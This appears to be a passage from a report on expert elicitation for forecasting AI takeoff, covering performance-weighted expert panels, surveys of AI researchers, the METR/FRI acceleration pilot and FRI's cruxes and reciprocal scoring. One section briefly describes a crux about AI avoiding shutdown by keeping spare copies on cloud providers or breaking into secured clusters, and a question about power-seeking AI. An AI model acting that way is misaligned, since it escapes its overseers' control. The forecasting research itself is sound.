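Cooke and Goossens collected 45 expert panels on subjects such as nuclear safety, volcanoes and water pollution. In 15 panels, performance weighting gave all the weight to a single expert. The performance-weighted forecast had a higher product of calibration and information than the equal-weighted forecast in 44 of the 45 panels. But the organisers had chosen the weights and the cut-off to do well on the same questions they then used for the comparison.

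Clemen objected that this doesn't show how the weights perform on new questions. Clemen tested this by removing one seed question at a time, recalculating the weights from the rest, and using them to predict the missing answer. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies. If each method were equally likely to win each study, a result at least this good would occur 21% of the time.

In *Response to discussants*, Cooke (2008) replied with a different test. It used half of the seed questions in each of 13 studies to set the weights and the other half to test them, then swapped the halves. Performance weights did better in 20 of the 26 runs. If the runs were independent, the probability of this happening by chance would be about 0.001, but the two runs from each study share the same experts.

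Cooke also argued that testing performance weights by removing one question at a time is biased against them. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads, another gives it 20%, and ten tosses produce five heads and five tails. Weights based on how well each expert's forecast fits the tosses are equal, so the combined forecast is 50%. If the tester removes one tail, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, and the combined forecast gives the missing tail only a 32% chance. The same happens whichever toss is removed, so the weighted forecast looks about 100 times worse than it should.

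The example is less damaging than it seems because it assumes the tosses came out exactly even. Averaged over all the sequences a coin could produce, removing one toss at a time correctly measures how well weights based on nine tosses predict a tenth. But this holds for scores that add up over questions, which the calibration score does not, so Clemen's test may still have been somewhat unfair.

Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani (2014), in *The effect of the number of seed variables on the performance*, tried every possible split of the seed questions rather than choose one. Ten questions can be split in 1,022 ways. Colson and Cooke corrected some errors in the code and applied it to newer studies. They preferred splits that use 80% of the questions to set the weights, because weights based on fewer questions were unstable. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without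 uncertainty quantification and weighting*, later extended this work to 49 studies, including the same 33.

| Test | Questions held back for testing | Performance weights beat equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Cooke and Goossens | None | 44 of 45 panels |
| Clemen | One at a time | 9 of 14 studies |
| Cooke | Half | 20 of 26 runs |
| Eggstaff and colleagues | Every possible split | 45 of 62 studies |
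| Colson and Cooke | 20% | 26 of 33 studies |
| Cooke and colleagues | 20% | 42 of 49 studies |

Weighting experts by performance has a smaller advantage on questions that weren't used to set the weights. In Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, the product of calibration and information was 3.4 times as high with performance weights as with equal weights when both were tested on the questions used to set the weights, and 1.4 times as high on held-back questions.

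The remaining advantage of performance weights comes from narrower ranges. On held-back questions in the 49 studies, the average calibration score was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights, but the performance-weighted forecasts were much more informative. Their combined score is higher because the method multiplies calibration by informativeness. Someone who mainly worries about missing an extreme outcome, as many people concerned about takeoff do, could reasonably prefer equal weights.

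Performance weighting also depends on having at least one good expert in the panel. About three quarters of the 530 experts in these studies had calibration scores below 0.05, and its advantage was larger in panels where the best expert scored well. To check whether the differences between experts were just luck, Cooke and colleagues randomly swapped answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times. The real panel's average calibration score was in the top 5% of the swapped versions in 20 studies, compared with the two or three expected if luck explained everything. Some experts are therefore consistently better than others, at least within one set of questions.

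It is hard to identify which experts deserve the most weight. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 test questions, the researchers calculated weights from every possible set of 13 questions. Eight experts received some weight at least once, and seven of those eight had weights that ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on which questions were used.

### Equal weights and the median

Performance weights can change even a simple forecast substantially. In the earlier example, five experts gave 10%, 20%, 30%, 60% and 80%. If the one who said 60% did best on the seed questions and got 70% of the weight, with the others sharing the rest equally, the combined forecast would be about 53%, compared with an unweighted average of 40% and a median of 30%. The median limits the effect of one extreme answer but doesn't reflect how well each expert did on the seed questions.

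Cooke and colleagues also compared the accuracy of different ways of combining forecasts, using 570 seed questions. Averaging the experts' whole distributions with equal weights and taking the median of the result gave a typical error 32% smaller than averaging the experts' medians. With performance weights, the reduction was 39%. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking experts for ranges and averaging their whole distributions. The extra gain from the weights may be overstated, because Cooke and colleagues used the same questions to set the weights and measure the errors.

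In a study of food-borne illness, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The correct answer was 200. A few very high estimates pulled the average of the experts' medians up to 533, but the medians of both combined distributions were close to 200.

Averaging the experts' percentiles is also a mistake when they disagree strongly. If one expert's 90% range for the length of takeoff is 0 to 1 year and another's is 10 to 11 years, the averaged range is 5 to 6 years, which both experts consider very unlikely. Averaging their probability distributions instead keeps both possibilities.

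Other evidence on medians is mixed. Colson and Cooke report that in Eggstaff and colleagues' tests, the performance-weighted median was closer to the truth than the equal-weighted one in 74% of 75 million predictions, though the predictions overlap heavily. Cooke's 2008 reply mentions an earlier experiment that found no significant difference. None of these comparisons included the median across experts, which METR reported in its survey.

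### Seed questions for takeoff

Hanea and Nane rank seed questions by how closely they resemble the questions of interest. The best ones ask about future results in the same field, while questions about past results in a neighbouring field are a last resort. Seed questions should have the same format as the real ones and require reasoning under uncertainty rather than recall. If the subject spans several disciplines, the seed questions should be balanced across them. For takeoff, a test of only benchmark questions would favour machine learning researchers over economists.

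Several kinds of question about AI could resolve within months.

| Seed question | When the answer arrives | Weakness as a test for acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Top score on a named benchmark on a set date | On that date | Scores may follow the old trend until AI does most of the research. A benchmark near its maximum can't show a speed-up |
| Compute used to train the largest AI model released this year | At the end of the year, if the company publishes it or outsiders can estimate it | Depends largely on chips that companies ordered long before |
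| A named AI company's revenue next quarter | When the company reports it | Depends on prices and customers as well as research |
| How much faster engineers finish set tasks with AI, in a trial already under way | When the trial ends | Faster work on separate tasks may not speed up research as a whole |

Cooke and Goossens think organisers should ask whether an expert who was overconfident and wrong on the seed questions deserves as much influence on the real question as one who was accurate. The overconfident expert clearly deserves less influence on a forecast of next year's benchmark scores. For a question about acceleration, the answer depends on what the seed questions tested. All four kinds test whether experts know how uncertain they are about AI, but only trials of research speed-ups bear directly on whether AI makes research faster. Organisers are unlikely to find 15 such trials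 with separate causes.

Skill at one kind of judgement may not carry over even to a related kind. Hanea and Nane cite studies in which experts who were good at giving ranges for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on each other. Forecasting acceleration largely requires judging such dependence, since acceleration depends on how labour, compute and better algorithms affect one another.

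Two older panels faced a similar gap between the seeds and the real questions. In a Dutch study of flood defences, the seed questions were about how predicted and measured water levels would compare at about 2 metres above the baseline. The real questions were about the same comparison above 3.5 metres, where the study had no known answers. In a study of space debris, the seeds were the numbers of tracked pieces that entered orbit each year from 1961 to 1986. The experts assumed steady growth, but the numbers were almost random. Cooke and Goossens concluded that the experts had no knowledge relevant to those seeds.

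Questions that share a cause are a further problem, because the chi-square test assumes independence. In a study of how radioactive particles settle on surfaces, 13 of 14 answers were above the equal-weighted medians, and the calibration score was 0.001. In the extreme case, where ten answers always fall in the same bin, a perfectly calibrated expert has a 90% chance of seeing all ten in one of the two middle bins, which gives a calibration score of about 0.001. Otherwise the score is lower. Experts could therefore lose their weight because of a single surprise, such as a surge in AI progress that moved all the seeds together.

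### Seeds from a steady period

Test questions about AI will mostly cover the years before any takeoff. If trends are steady in those years, experts who forecast by extending them will get more weight.

Suppose twenty seed questions ask how much different measures of AI progress will rise in a year, each on a scale where the usual rise is 10 points. A trend-follower gives percentiles of 8, 10 and 12 for each. A second expert, who thinks an acceleration could begin during the year, gives 8, 11 and 25. The year turns out to be ordinary. One measure rises by less than 8 points, nine by between 8 and 10, five by between 10 and 11, four by between 11 and 12, and one by just over 12.

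| | Trend-follower | Expert who expects a break |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in the four bins | 1, 9, 9, 1 | 1, 14, 5, 0 |
| Calibration score | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| Information score | 1.21 | 0.26 |
| Share of the weight | 98% | 2% |

For the following year, with the same percentiles, the combined forecast puts the probability of a rise of more than 20 points at about 3%. With equal weights, it would be 12%.

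If the twenty questions had separate causes, the evidence against the second expert would be strong. But the answers may all depend on whether AI research sped up that year. The trend-follower gave a 95% probability to a rise of no more than 12 points, and the second expert gave it 53%. If one event decides all the answers, an ordinary year favours the trend-follower by only about 1.8 to 1, but the classical model gives the trend-follower about 50 times as much weight as the second expert.

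Organisers can reduce this error by counting a group of related questions as fewer questions. In the flood study, Cooke and Goossens counted 47 seed questions as 10, because many were repeated measurements of the same thing. If the organisers here count the twenty questions as two, the second expert's calibration score rises to 0.89 and the ratio of the weights falls to about 5 to 1. The remaining difference comes almost entirely from the second expert's ranges, which are wider because of the possibility in dispute.

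The bias doesn't affect everyone who expects a takeoff. Someone who expects a break from the trend in 2030 can extend the trend on questions about 2027 without lowering their score. But their high weight is then little evidence for their view of 2030, because the trend-follower gave the same answers. Seed questions taken from a period of rapid acceleration would have the opposite bias, and the trend-follower would lose almost all influence.

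The validation studies don't show whether weights set before a sharp change in conditions remain useful after it. Most split one panel's seed questions into two groups, using one to set the weights and the other to test them, so both usually came from similar conditions. Few studies could compare forecasts with later outcomes. One tested five property experts on office rents in Dutch cities, and the actual rents of a firm's buildings became known a year later. The gap between those test questions and the later outcomes was still much smaller than the gap between today's AI trends and a takeoff.

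Organisers could include test questions about past breaks in a trend, such as how fast output grew after a factory was electrified, using cases the experts don't know. Hanea and Nane would class these questions as a last resort because they concern past results from another field, but experts who leave room for abrupt change would at least score better on them. The organisers would still have to decide how many of the cases should contain a break, and that choice would partly determine which experts get the most weight.

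For questions about the next year or so, performance weights are reasonable if there are at least 15 seed questions whose outcomes have largely separate causes. For takeoff itself, equal weights are the safer default. Cooke and Goossens see no scientific objection to equal weights as long as the combined forecast is acceptably calibrated. Organisers who also calculate performance weights can publish both combined forecasts alongside each expert's own. Readers can then see whether a low probability of takeoff comes from most of the panel or from one expert who scored well on seed questions in a year when little changed.

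## What elicitation studies of AI acceleration found

The largest studies of what experts expect from AI acceleration are surveys, in which researchers answer once, alone, and nobody scores their answers. A few smaller projects have used more of the procedure described so far. Their organisers brought in superforecasters, asked for conditional forecasts or had participants argue for weeks, and looked for early events that would change participants' minds.

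### Surveys of AI researchers

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. They defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as AI that matches or beats a typical human in most professions. They asked respondents to assume that HLMI will exist at some point, and to estimate how likely it was that AI greatly surpassing every human in most professions would follow within two years and within thirty years. The median answers were 10% and 75%.

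| Group | Replies | Within 2 years | Within 30 years | 2-year figure if the chance is the same every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 10% | 60% | 6% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 15% | 90% | 14% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 | 5% | 55% | 5% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 5% | 50% | 5% |
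| All | 170 of 549 | 10% | 75% | 9% |

The last column converts the thirty-year answers to two-year probabilities, assuming the chance is the same every year. If *P* is the thirty-year probability, the two-year probability is 1 − (1 − *P*)^(2/30). The median two-year answers in three of the four groups almost exactly match this number, so they show no sign that the typical respondent expected anything special in the first two years, when AI that improves itself should make the most difference. A minority did, since the average two-year answer was 19%, almost twice the median.

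The pooled figures also depend on who replied. People who had attended the conferences on artificial general intelligence supplied 42% of the replies and gave the highest probabilities.

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 and again found a median probability of 10% that AI would be vastly better than humans two years after HLMI. Forecasts of when HLMI would arrive were much less stable. Sarma and colleagues note that the median date for a 50% chance of HLMI moved from 2060 to 2047 between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and that different wordings produce substantially different answers. The steady 10% could reflect a settled view of takeoff, or it could be the number people tend to choose for something that seems unlikely but possible.

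Nobody can score these answers yet, because the two-year period starts only when HLMI exists. Observers may also disagree about whether it exists. Müller and Bostrom later thought they might have specified whether "most professions" meant most kinds of job or the jobs that most people do, and one expert told them it was impossible to say what a typical human is. Even if everyone agreed that HLMI had arrived in 2030, nobody could score the thirty-year answers until 2060, and thousands of respondents would then be scored against a single outcome.

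AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. One of its questions can be scored. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that the median respondent expected AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds more open problems. A respondent with that median who assumed the same chance every year would have put the probability of a solution that early at about 4%. This counts against the respondents' forecasts of what AI can do, but it doesn't test what they expect to happen after HLMI. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) now collects dated forecasts on many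 such questions from its LEAP panel.

Interviews can uncover the reasons behind forecasts. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with leading researchers who work on AI systems for AI research, and who were divided over whether an intelligence explosion is possible. The paper's definition shows how hard it is to word a question about one. It defines an intelligence explosion as AI developing better AI, "faster and better than the last time", which leads to exponential growth. But effective compute has already been growing exponentially for years, doubling at a roughly steady rate. If each doubling took less time than the one before, growth would be faster than exponential.

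### The threefold-acceleration pilot

METR and FRI tried to define acceleration more precisely in a pilot survey published in August 2025. They asked for the probability that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. If it grew fourfold a year in those six years, it grew about 4,100-fold in total. To grow that much in two years, it would have to grow 64-fold a year, because tripling the pace cubes the yearly factor.

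The question is stricter than it looks because the whole two-year period must end before 2029, so it must start by the beginning of 2027. If progress continued at the old pace through 2027, 2028 would need five years' worth of progress. If the speed-up began only in the middle of 2028, the pace in the second half of that year would have to be nine times the old one. Someone who expects an abrupt takeoff in late 2028 should therefore give a low probability. Lifland and colleagues report that by November 2026, METR put one company's pace at about twice its historical rate.

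METR and FRI also had to define growth in effective compute. They compared an earlier AI model with a later, better one and asked how many times more compute a team would have needed to match the later model using the earlier algorithms, given about three months to adapt those algorithms to the larger scale.

Researchers had often compared models by how well they predict text, but that measure misses improvements made after the main training run, such as training a model to reason step by step. METR and FRI instead defined the comparison by how a hypothetical panel of experts would judge the models' relative economic value, using benchmarks and other investigations. Because no such panel existed, there was nobody to resolve the question.

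Ten superforecasters and eight AI experts took part. METR and FRI chose the experts for technical research experience or experience in forecasting AI. All eight had some practice forecasting AI trends, and one had a doctorate in computer science. METR warns that the experts don't represent AI researchers in general.

| What participants were to suppose | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
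| Nothing | 20% | 8% |
| AI does better than human researchers at open-ended projects that take a month | 20.5% | 18% |
| AI beats human scores on the day-long tasks in RE-Bench | Little change | Little change |
| A panel of experts agrees that AI can replace human researchers | More likely than not | Some far more sceptical |

Both groups thought improvements after the main training run were the part of effective compute most likely to accelerate, and that a large acceleration in physical compute was unlikely. RE-Bench results changed their views little because many already expected AI to pass the human level on that benchmark by 2027. One participant gave this at least a 50% chance, partly because developers would train for the test, even unintentionally. Another thought the benchmark did not measure novelty and open-ended planning, which matter more for speeding up research.

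METR concludes that seeing whether AI can compete with humans on month-long projects would resolve most of the disagreement about acceleration. This is true only if AI turns out to be able to. Suppose both groups give that a 30% chance, and treat each group's median as one person's view. For the probabilities to add up, the superforecasters must give the acceleration about 3.7% if AI can't do the projects, because

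0.3 × 18% + 0.7 × 3.7% ≈ 8%.

The experts must give it 19.8%. The gap between the groups, now 12 points, would shrink to 2.5 points if AI could do the projects and grow to 16 if it couldn't. The average of these two gaps, weighted by the probability of each result, is still 12 points. If two people agree on how likely a condition is, and their forecasts would be closer after one result, they must be further apart after the other, unless one of the results would reverse whose forecast is higher.

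Strangely, the experts' medians also imply that a threefold acceleration by 2029 is almost as likely if AI can't do a month of research as if it can. Some experts may have expected the speed-up to come from elsewhere, but the medians may also be misleading. With eight experts, each median is halfway between the middle two answers, which may come from different people on different questions. METR calls some of the combined figures fragile because participants' answers to some questions differed by several orders of magnitude.

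Participants seem to have understood the terms differently, despite the long definitions. Most experts took a threefold acceleration to mean that artificial general intelligence had arrived, while superforecasters were split. METR's summary also describes the threshold in two ways. The formal question uses progress from 2018 to 2024 as the baseline, but the introduction describes fitting the progress of the past three years, from before ChatGPT to GPT-5, into every year. If progress in those three years was already 1.5 times as fast as from 2018 to 2024, the formal question requires only a doubling of the recent pace, while the introduction's version requires a tripling.

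The two groups differed much more about what AI would do to society. Both estimated the probability of four extreme events, including world energy use doubling or halving within a year and disasters on the scale of COVID-19. For every event, the experts' median was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups' forecasts rose by similar proportions when they assumed a threefold or even a tenfold acceleration, so the gap remained. Superforecasters expected physical and technical limits, and people's reactions, to prevent such events.

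Energy use is easier to check than effective compute because agencies publish figures for it every year. If world energy use doubled in a year, that would favour the experts' forecasts over the superforecasters' by at least 36 to 1. If no such doubling happened by the deadline, that would favour the superforecasters' forecasts by only about 1.2 to 1. Even if none of the four events happened, the evidence for the superforecasters wouldn't be much stronger, since all four depend largely on whether AI becomes very powerful.

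FRI also asked participants to answer unrelated general-knowledge questions with probabilities, so that it could compare the AI forecasts of the more accurate participants with those of the rest. General knowledge is a distant substitute for seed questions about AI, and with only eighteen people the comparison can show little. To have an 80% chance of reaching statistical significance, the correlation between accuracy and the AI forecasts would have to be about 0.6, which is very strong for a relationship of this kind.

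Later writers have used the pilot for more than it can support. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists it among the best evidence in favour of acceleration, as a prediction of "an 8–20% chance". Those figures are two groups' medians, and individual answers varied far more than the range suggests. The paper places the pilot beside a May 2026 forecast by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 some AI system could build its own successor without help. Clark was forecasting an ability, while the pilot's participants were forecasting a rate of growth sustained for two years, so his higher figure doesn't mean that opinion had shifted.

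### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, FRI had already studied whether long discussion could bring such groups closer to agreement. It ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Eleven participants were worried that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and eleven were sceptical. The worried participants were all experts on AI or its risks, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters.

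The participants read background material, wrote forecasts, and argued online and in video calls for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median worried participant 31. FRI asked them to propose cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their forecasts for 2100 as much as possible. Most of these questions would be answered by 2030. For each crux, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely they would consider the catastrophe if the event did or did not happen.

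The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, though not only because of the arguments. Three of the six in that group who lowered their forecasts credited the political and public attention that AI risk began to receive after the release of GPT-4. Misunderstanding explains little of the remaining gap, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

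A good crux is a question whose answer the two sides predict differently. Suppose an enthusiast gives a fast takeoff a 50% chance, a sceptic gives it 10%, and they consider whether AI will be able to do month-long research projects by a certain date.

| | Enthusiast | Sceptic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI can do the projects | 80% | 20% | |
| Fast takeoff, if it can | 60% | 30% | 30 points |
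| Fast takeoff, if it can't | 10% | 5% | 5 points |
| Fast takeoff, today | 50% | 10% | 40 points |

The gap between the two forecasters shrinks whatever happens, because each result surprises one of them. FRI found no crux nearly as good as this. The best short-term crux was whether an organisation such as METR, then called ARC Evals, would find before 2030 that AI could act autonomously in certain dangerous ways. For the typical pair of participants, the answer was expected to narrow a gap of 22.7 points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

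Forecasters could interpret even this crux differently. One criterion was that the AI could avoid being shut down outside a controlled environment. A reader of the results pointed out that this might mean keeping spare copies with several commercial cloud providers or breaking into secured private computing clusters, which is much harder. Two forecasters who agreed about what AI will be able to do could therefore give different probabilities.

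The cruxes may have explained so little because the groups disagreed about the later period. They differed on how long it would take AI to far exceed humans in every relevant field, how often AI would develop dangerous goals, and how well society would respond. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause a large fall in population, very low well-being or extinction. For many participants, then, the dispute was partly about speed. Sceptics started from how slowly the world usually changes, while the worried group started from what happened to other large animals when humans arrived. These are rival reference classes, like those for economic growth, and neither group adopted the other's after eight weeks of discussion.

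Nobody will be able to usefully score the forecasts of catastrophe. Catastrophe meant either human extinction, which would leave no one to score them, or a collapse in which world output stays below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. Only the cruxes can be scored, and most of them resolve by 2030. If the sceptics do better on those, it will still be unclear how far to trust their forecasts for 2100, because both groups thought the cruxes had little to do with whether a catastrophe would happen by then.

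Some participants considered it very informative whether their peers would change their minds by 2030. They may have been deferring to people they trusted, or they may have reasoned that those people would change their minds only if they learned something important. Such a crux can be useful to a forecaster, but it doesn't identify what the new information would be.

### Choosing questions by their value of information

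FRI had also been testing a more systematic way to find informative questions. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes interviews of about an hour each with 21 experts and three superforecasters. Interviewees first gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They then named events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would change that probability a lot, usually one event for each of three successive dates. The interviewers promised $1,000 to anyone whose interview produced one of the most valuable questions.

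The result is a conditional tree, in which each event multiplies the probability of the final outcome by some factor. A tree for takeoff might start with a 20% chance of a threefold acceleration. If AI could do month-long research projects by 2027, an expert might multiply that chance by 1.5, to 30%. If a leading company then also dismissed half of its researchers, the expert might double it to 60%. The events don't have to cause the outcome, so experts can draw a tree without agreeing on a causal model. Interviewees learned the method in about ten minutes.

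McCaslin and colleagues had a separate team turn interviewees' ideas into 75 resolvable questions, so interviewees didn't have to write resolution criteria. The team compared several wordings of each idea and looked for cases where a wording would give the wrong answer. They also adjusted thresholds so that neither answer was nearly certain. One question, for example, resolves as yes if AI systems in some country do any of several things by 2030, such as preventing at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

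Eight superforecasters then gave each question a probability and stated how either answer would change their forecast of extinction. From these numbers, McCaslin and colleagues calculated each question's value of information (VOI), which is how much a person expects to learn about the final outcome from the answer. There are several ways to calculate it. One uses the log score. If someone gives an event probability *p* and reports it honestly, their expected log penalty is

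*H*(*p*) = −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*).

Let *u* be the person's present probability for the final outcome, *c* the probability that the crux happens, and *u*₁ and *u*₀ what they would think about the final outcome if the crux did or didn't happen. Then

VOI = *H*(*u*) − [*c* *H*(*u*₁) + (1 − *c*) *H*(*u*₀)].

VOI is therefore the amount by which the person expects the answer to reduce their log penalty. Its maximum is *H*(*u*), the reduction they would expect from learning the final outcome. Dividing VOI by *H*(*u*) gives the share of their uncertainty that they expect the answer to remove.

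The superforecasters' medians in METR's pilot can serve as an example, with the same assumed 30% chance that AI can do month-long projects. Here *u* is 8%, *u*₁ is 18% and *u*₀ is 3.7%, so *H* is 0.279, 0.471 and 0.159 nats, respectively. Then

VOI = 0.279 − (0.3 × 0.471 + 0.7 × 0.159) ≈ 0.026 nats,

or about 9% of the maximum. For the experts' medians, the share is below 0.01%, because either answer would leave them close to 20%. The question would thus be a good one for superforecasters and nearly worthless for experts, if each group were one person. In reality, some experts may have moved up and others down. McCaslin and colleagues avoid this problem by calculating the share for each person before averaging.

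The formula gives little weight to dramatic events that a forecaster considers very unlikely. Suppose a forecaster gives a threefold acceleration an 8% chance, but would raise that to 90% if a company announced by next June that AI had replaced all its researchers. If the forecaster gives the announcement only a 0.1% chance, the question of whether it will happen removes less than 1% of the uncertainty, because the forecaster is almost certain the answer will be no, which would barely change the forecast.

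McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 questions from the interviews with the ten AI questions that had the most users on two forecasting platforms. The table lists the top five questions in each set, with the average share of uncertainty about extinction that superforecasters expected each question to remove.

| From interviews | Share | From platforms | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | 6.34% | Success in aligning superhuman AI | 0.28% |
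| AI deprives many people of basic rights or services | 3.55% | AI passes the Turing test in a well-known bet | 0.27% |
| Revenue from deep learning | 1.68% | Emulation of a brain | 0.23% |
| Developers must disable an AI that seeks power | 1.59% | AI matches human intelligence | 0.14% |
| Pathogens that could cause extinction become feasible | 1.37% | Restrictions on compute | 0.13% |

Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than every platform question. Among questions that resolve by 2030, interview questions were on average nine times as informative as platform questions, a difference that would arise by chance about 2.5% of the time. Among questions that resolve between 2050 and 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

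The comparison is less impressive than the ratio suggests. People use forecasting platforms to predict things that interest them, and nobody had chosen the popular questions for how informative they are about extinction. A skilled question writer aiming for informative questions might have done much better without any interviews. The best interview question also removes only about 6% of the uncertainty, and most of the others in the table remove under 2%.

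The evidence also comes from a panel of only eight people, who spent a minute or less on each judgement. They had to estimate small probabilities of events decades away, and small changes in those probabilities. Superforecasters learned most from questions about concrete harm, while experts also valued questions about advanced abilities and whether developers had aligned AI with human intentions. This difference is hard to explain from the sample because nearly all the experts were worried about AI and the superforecasters were relatively sceptical. It could come from their opinions about risk as easily as from their skill at forecasting.

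Organisers who study takeoff could keep the method and change the final question. More than a third of the questions from the interviews already concerned acceleration, as did almost half of those on the platforms. Organisers could also reduce the work by writing only one or two questions per interview, as McCaslin and colleagues suggest.

A final question about takeoff could also help test the values of information, which measure how much forecasters say they would change their minds if an event happened. People may react differently when it does happen. FRI can check this when its first questions resolve in 2030, but it can't learn by then whether forecasters were right to change their minds about extinction. If the final question covered the years before 2029, as METR's does, organisers could ask about events in 2027, record how forecasters revised their probabilities, and score the revisions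 two years later.

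## Questions settled by a judge or a later panel

METR's pilot defined a threefold acceleration by what a hypothetical panel of experts would say. Other organisers appoint a real person or panel and use their verdict to settle the question, a method called intersubjective resolution. It is useful when no instrument measures the thing in dispute, such as whether AI progress has been "rapid", and when the answer is decades away. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to studying existential risk because feedback on accuracy arrives too slowly. They also propose scoring people on how well they predict other forecasters' judgments.

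### Predicting another group's median

In reciprocal scoring, organisers recruit forecasters with strong track records and divide them into separate teams. Each forecaster's prize depends on how close their forecast comes to the other team's median. The organisers can pay the prizes immediately, without knowing the true answer.

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) explains why this might still encourage accuracy. Suppose Anna, Bob and Charlie estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could all answer zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and in each case nobody would gain by changing their answer alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious modelling, and everyone expects such modelling to lead to the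 same number, their best strategy is to do it too. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the accurate answer as a Schelling point, an answer people choose without communicating because each expects the others to choose it.

In a dispute about takeoff, careful work doesn't lead everyone to the same number. Suppose a believer in software-driven takeoff gives it a 50% chance but expects the other team's median to be 10%. If only the prize matters, this forecaster should report 10%. Karger and colleagues' mathematical model assumes that forecasters also care about the truth. If *α* is the weight on being right and *π* the weight on the prize, the best report is

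(*α* × own estimate + *π* × expected group forecast) / (*α* + *π*).

With equal weights, the believer would report 30%. The problem doesn't arise in the model because each forecaster's own estimate there is also their best guess of the group's forecast, which isn't true of people who know they hold a minority view.

Private information creates a similar incentive. A forecaster who has read an important untranslated article will score better by ignoring it if the other team won't have seen it. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is about 0.5%. Larger teams don't help someone with an unpopular causal model, because the other team may know the argument well and reject it.

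Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 on ten quantities they could check at the end of the month, such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices. They randomly assigned 1,284 online participants to three groups. The first group competed for prizes based on accuracy, and the second for prizes based on how close they came to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. The third group knew its prizes would go to people drawn at random.

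| Group | Median error score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Prizes for accuracy | −0.53 |
| Prizes for matching superforecasters | −0.52 |
| Prizes at random | −0.34 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 |

The first two groups were about equally accurate, and both did better than the third. On a second measure, which used all five percentiles people gave for each quantity, the accuracy group did slightly better than the matching group. That measure is hard to interpret because it adds up the squared distance of every percentile from the outcome, which penalises people for giving honest ranges.

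The experiment shows that a prize for matching good forecasters can motivate people about as well as a prize for accuracy. But the superforecasters were the most accurate group on these questions, so trying to match them was almost the same as trying to be right. No group has shown comparable accuracy on questions about takeoff.

Reciprocal scoring can also reward forecasts of things that will never happen. In a second study, two teams of a dozen strong forecasters estimated US deaths from COVID-19 under 13 policies or combinations of policies. An ordinary conditional question about mask mandates would have been misleading, because governments are more likely to impose mandates when many people are dying. Karger and colleagues instead asked how many people would die if the government introduced each policy immediately. Organisers could similarly reward forecasts of how fast takeoff would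 be if nobody intervened, with the prize depending on what the other team believed about that scenario.

In 2022, FRI used reciprocal scoring for the long-range questions in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast and debated for four months. Hadshar reports in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that the spread of superforecasters' dates for advanced AI narrowed by 38% during the tournament. They may have persuaded each other, or moved closer because the scoring rewarded agreement. The spread among the nine AI experts who answered grew by 35%, so the reward didn't force everyone to agree.

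### Nick Bostrom as judge

One of the tournament's questions asks whether a single person, Nick Bostrom, will affirm that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists by 2030, by 2050 and by 2100. In a survey after the tournament, FRI also asked directly for the probability of AGI by 2070. The survey defined AGI as AI that can cheaply replace human labour entirely or that transforms the world as profoundly.

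| Median forecast | Bostrom affirms by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | AGI by 2070, asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% | 13% |
| All experts | 3% | 45.5% | 85% | 25% |
| AI experts | 9% | 46% | 87% | 20% |

If Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030, the result will favour the AI experts' median over the superforecasters' by 9 to 1. If he does not, it will favour the superforecasters' median by about 1.1 to 1. Only five AI experts answered, and another five could easily have produced a different median.

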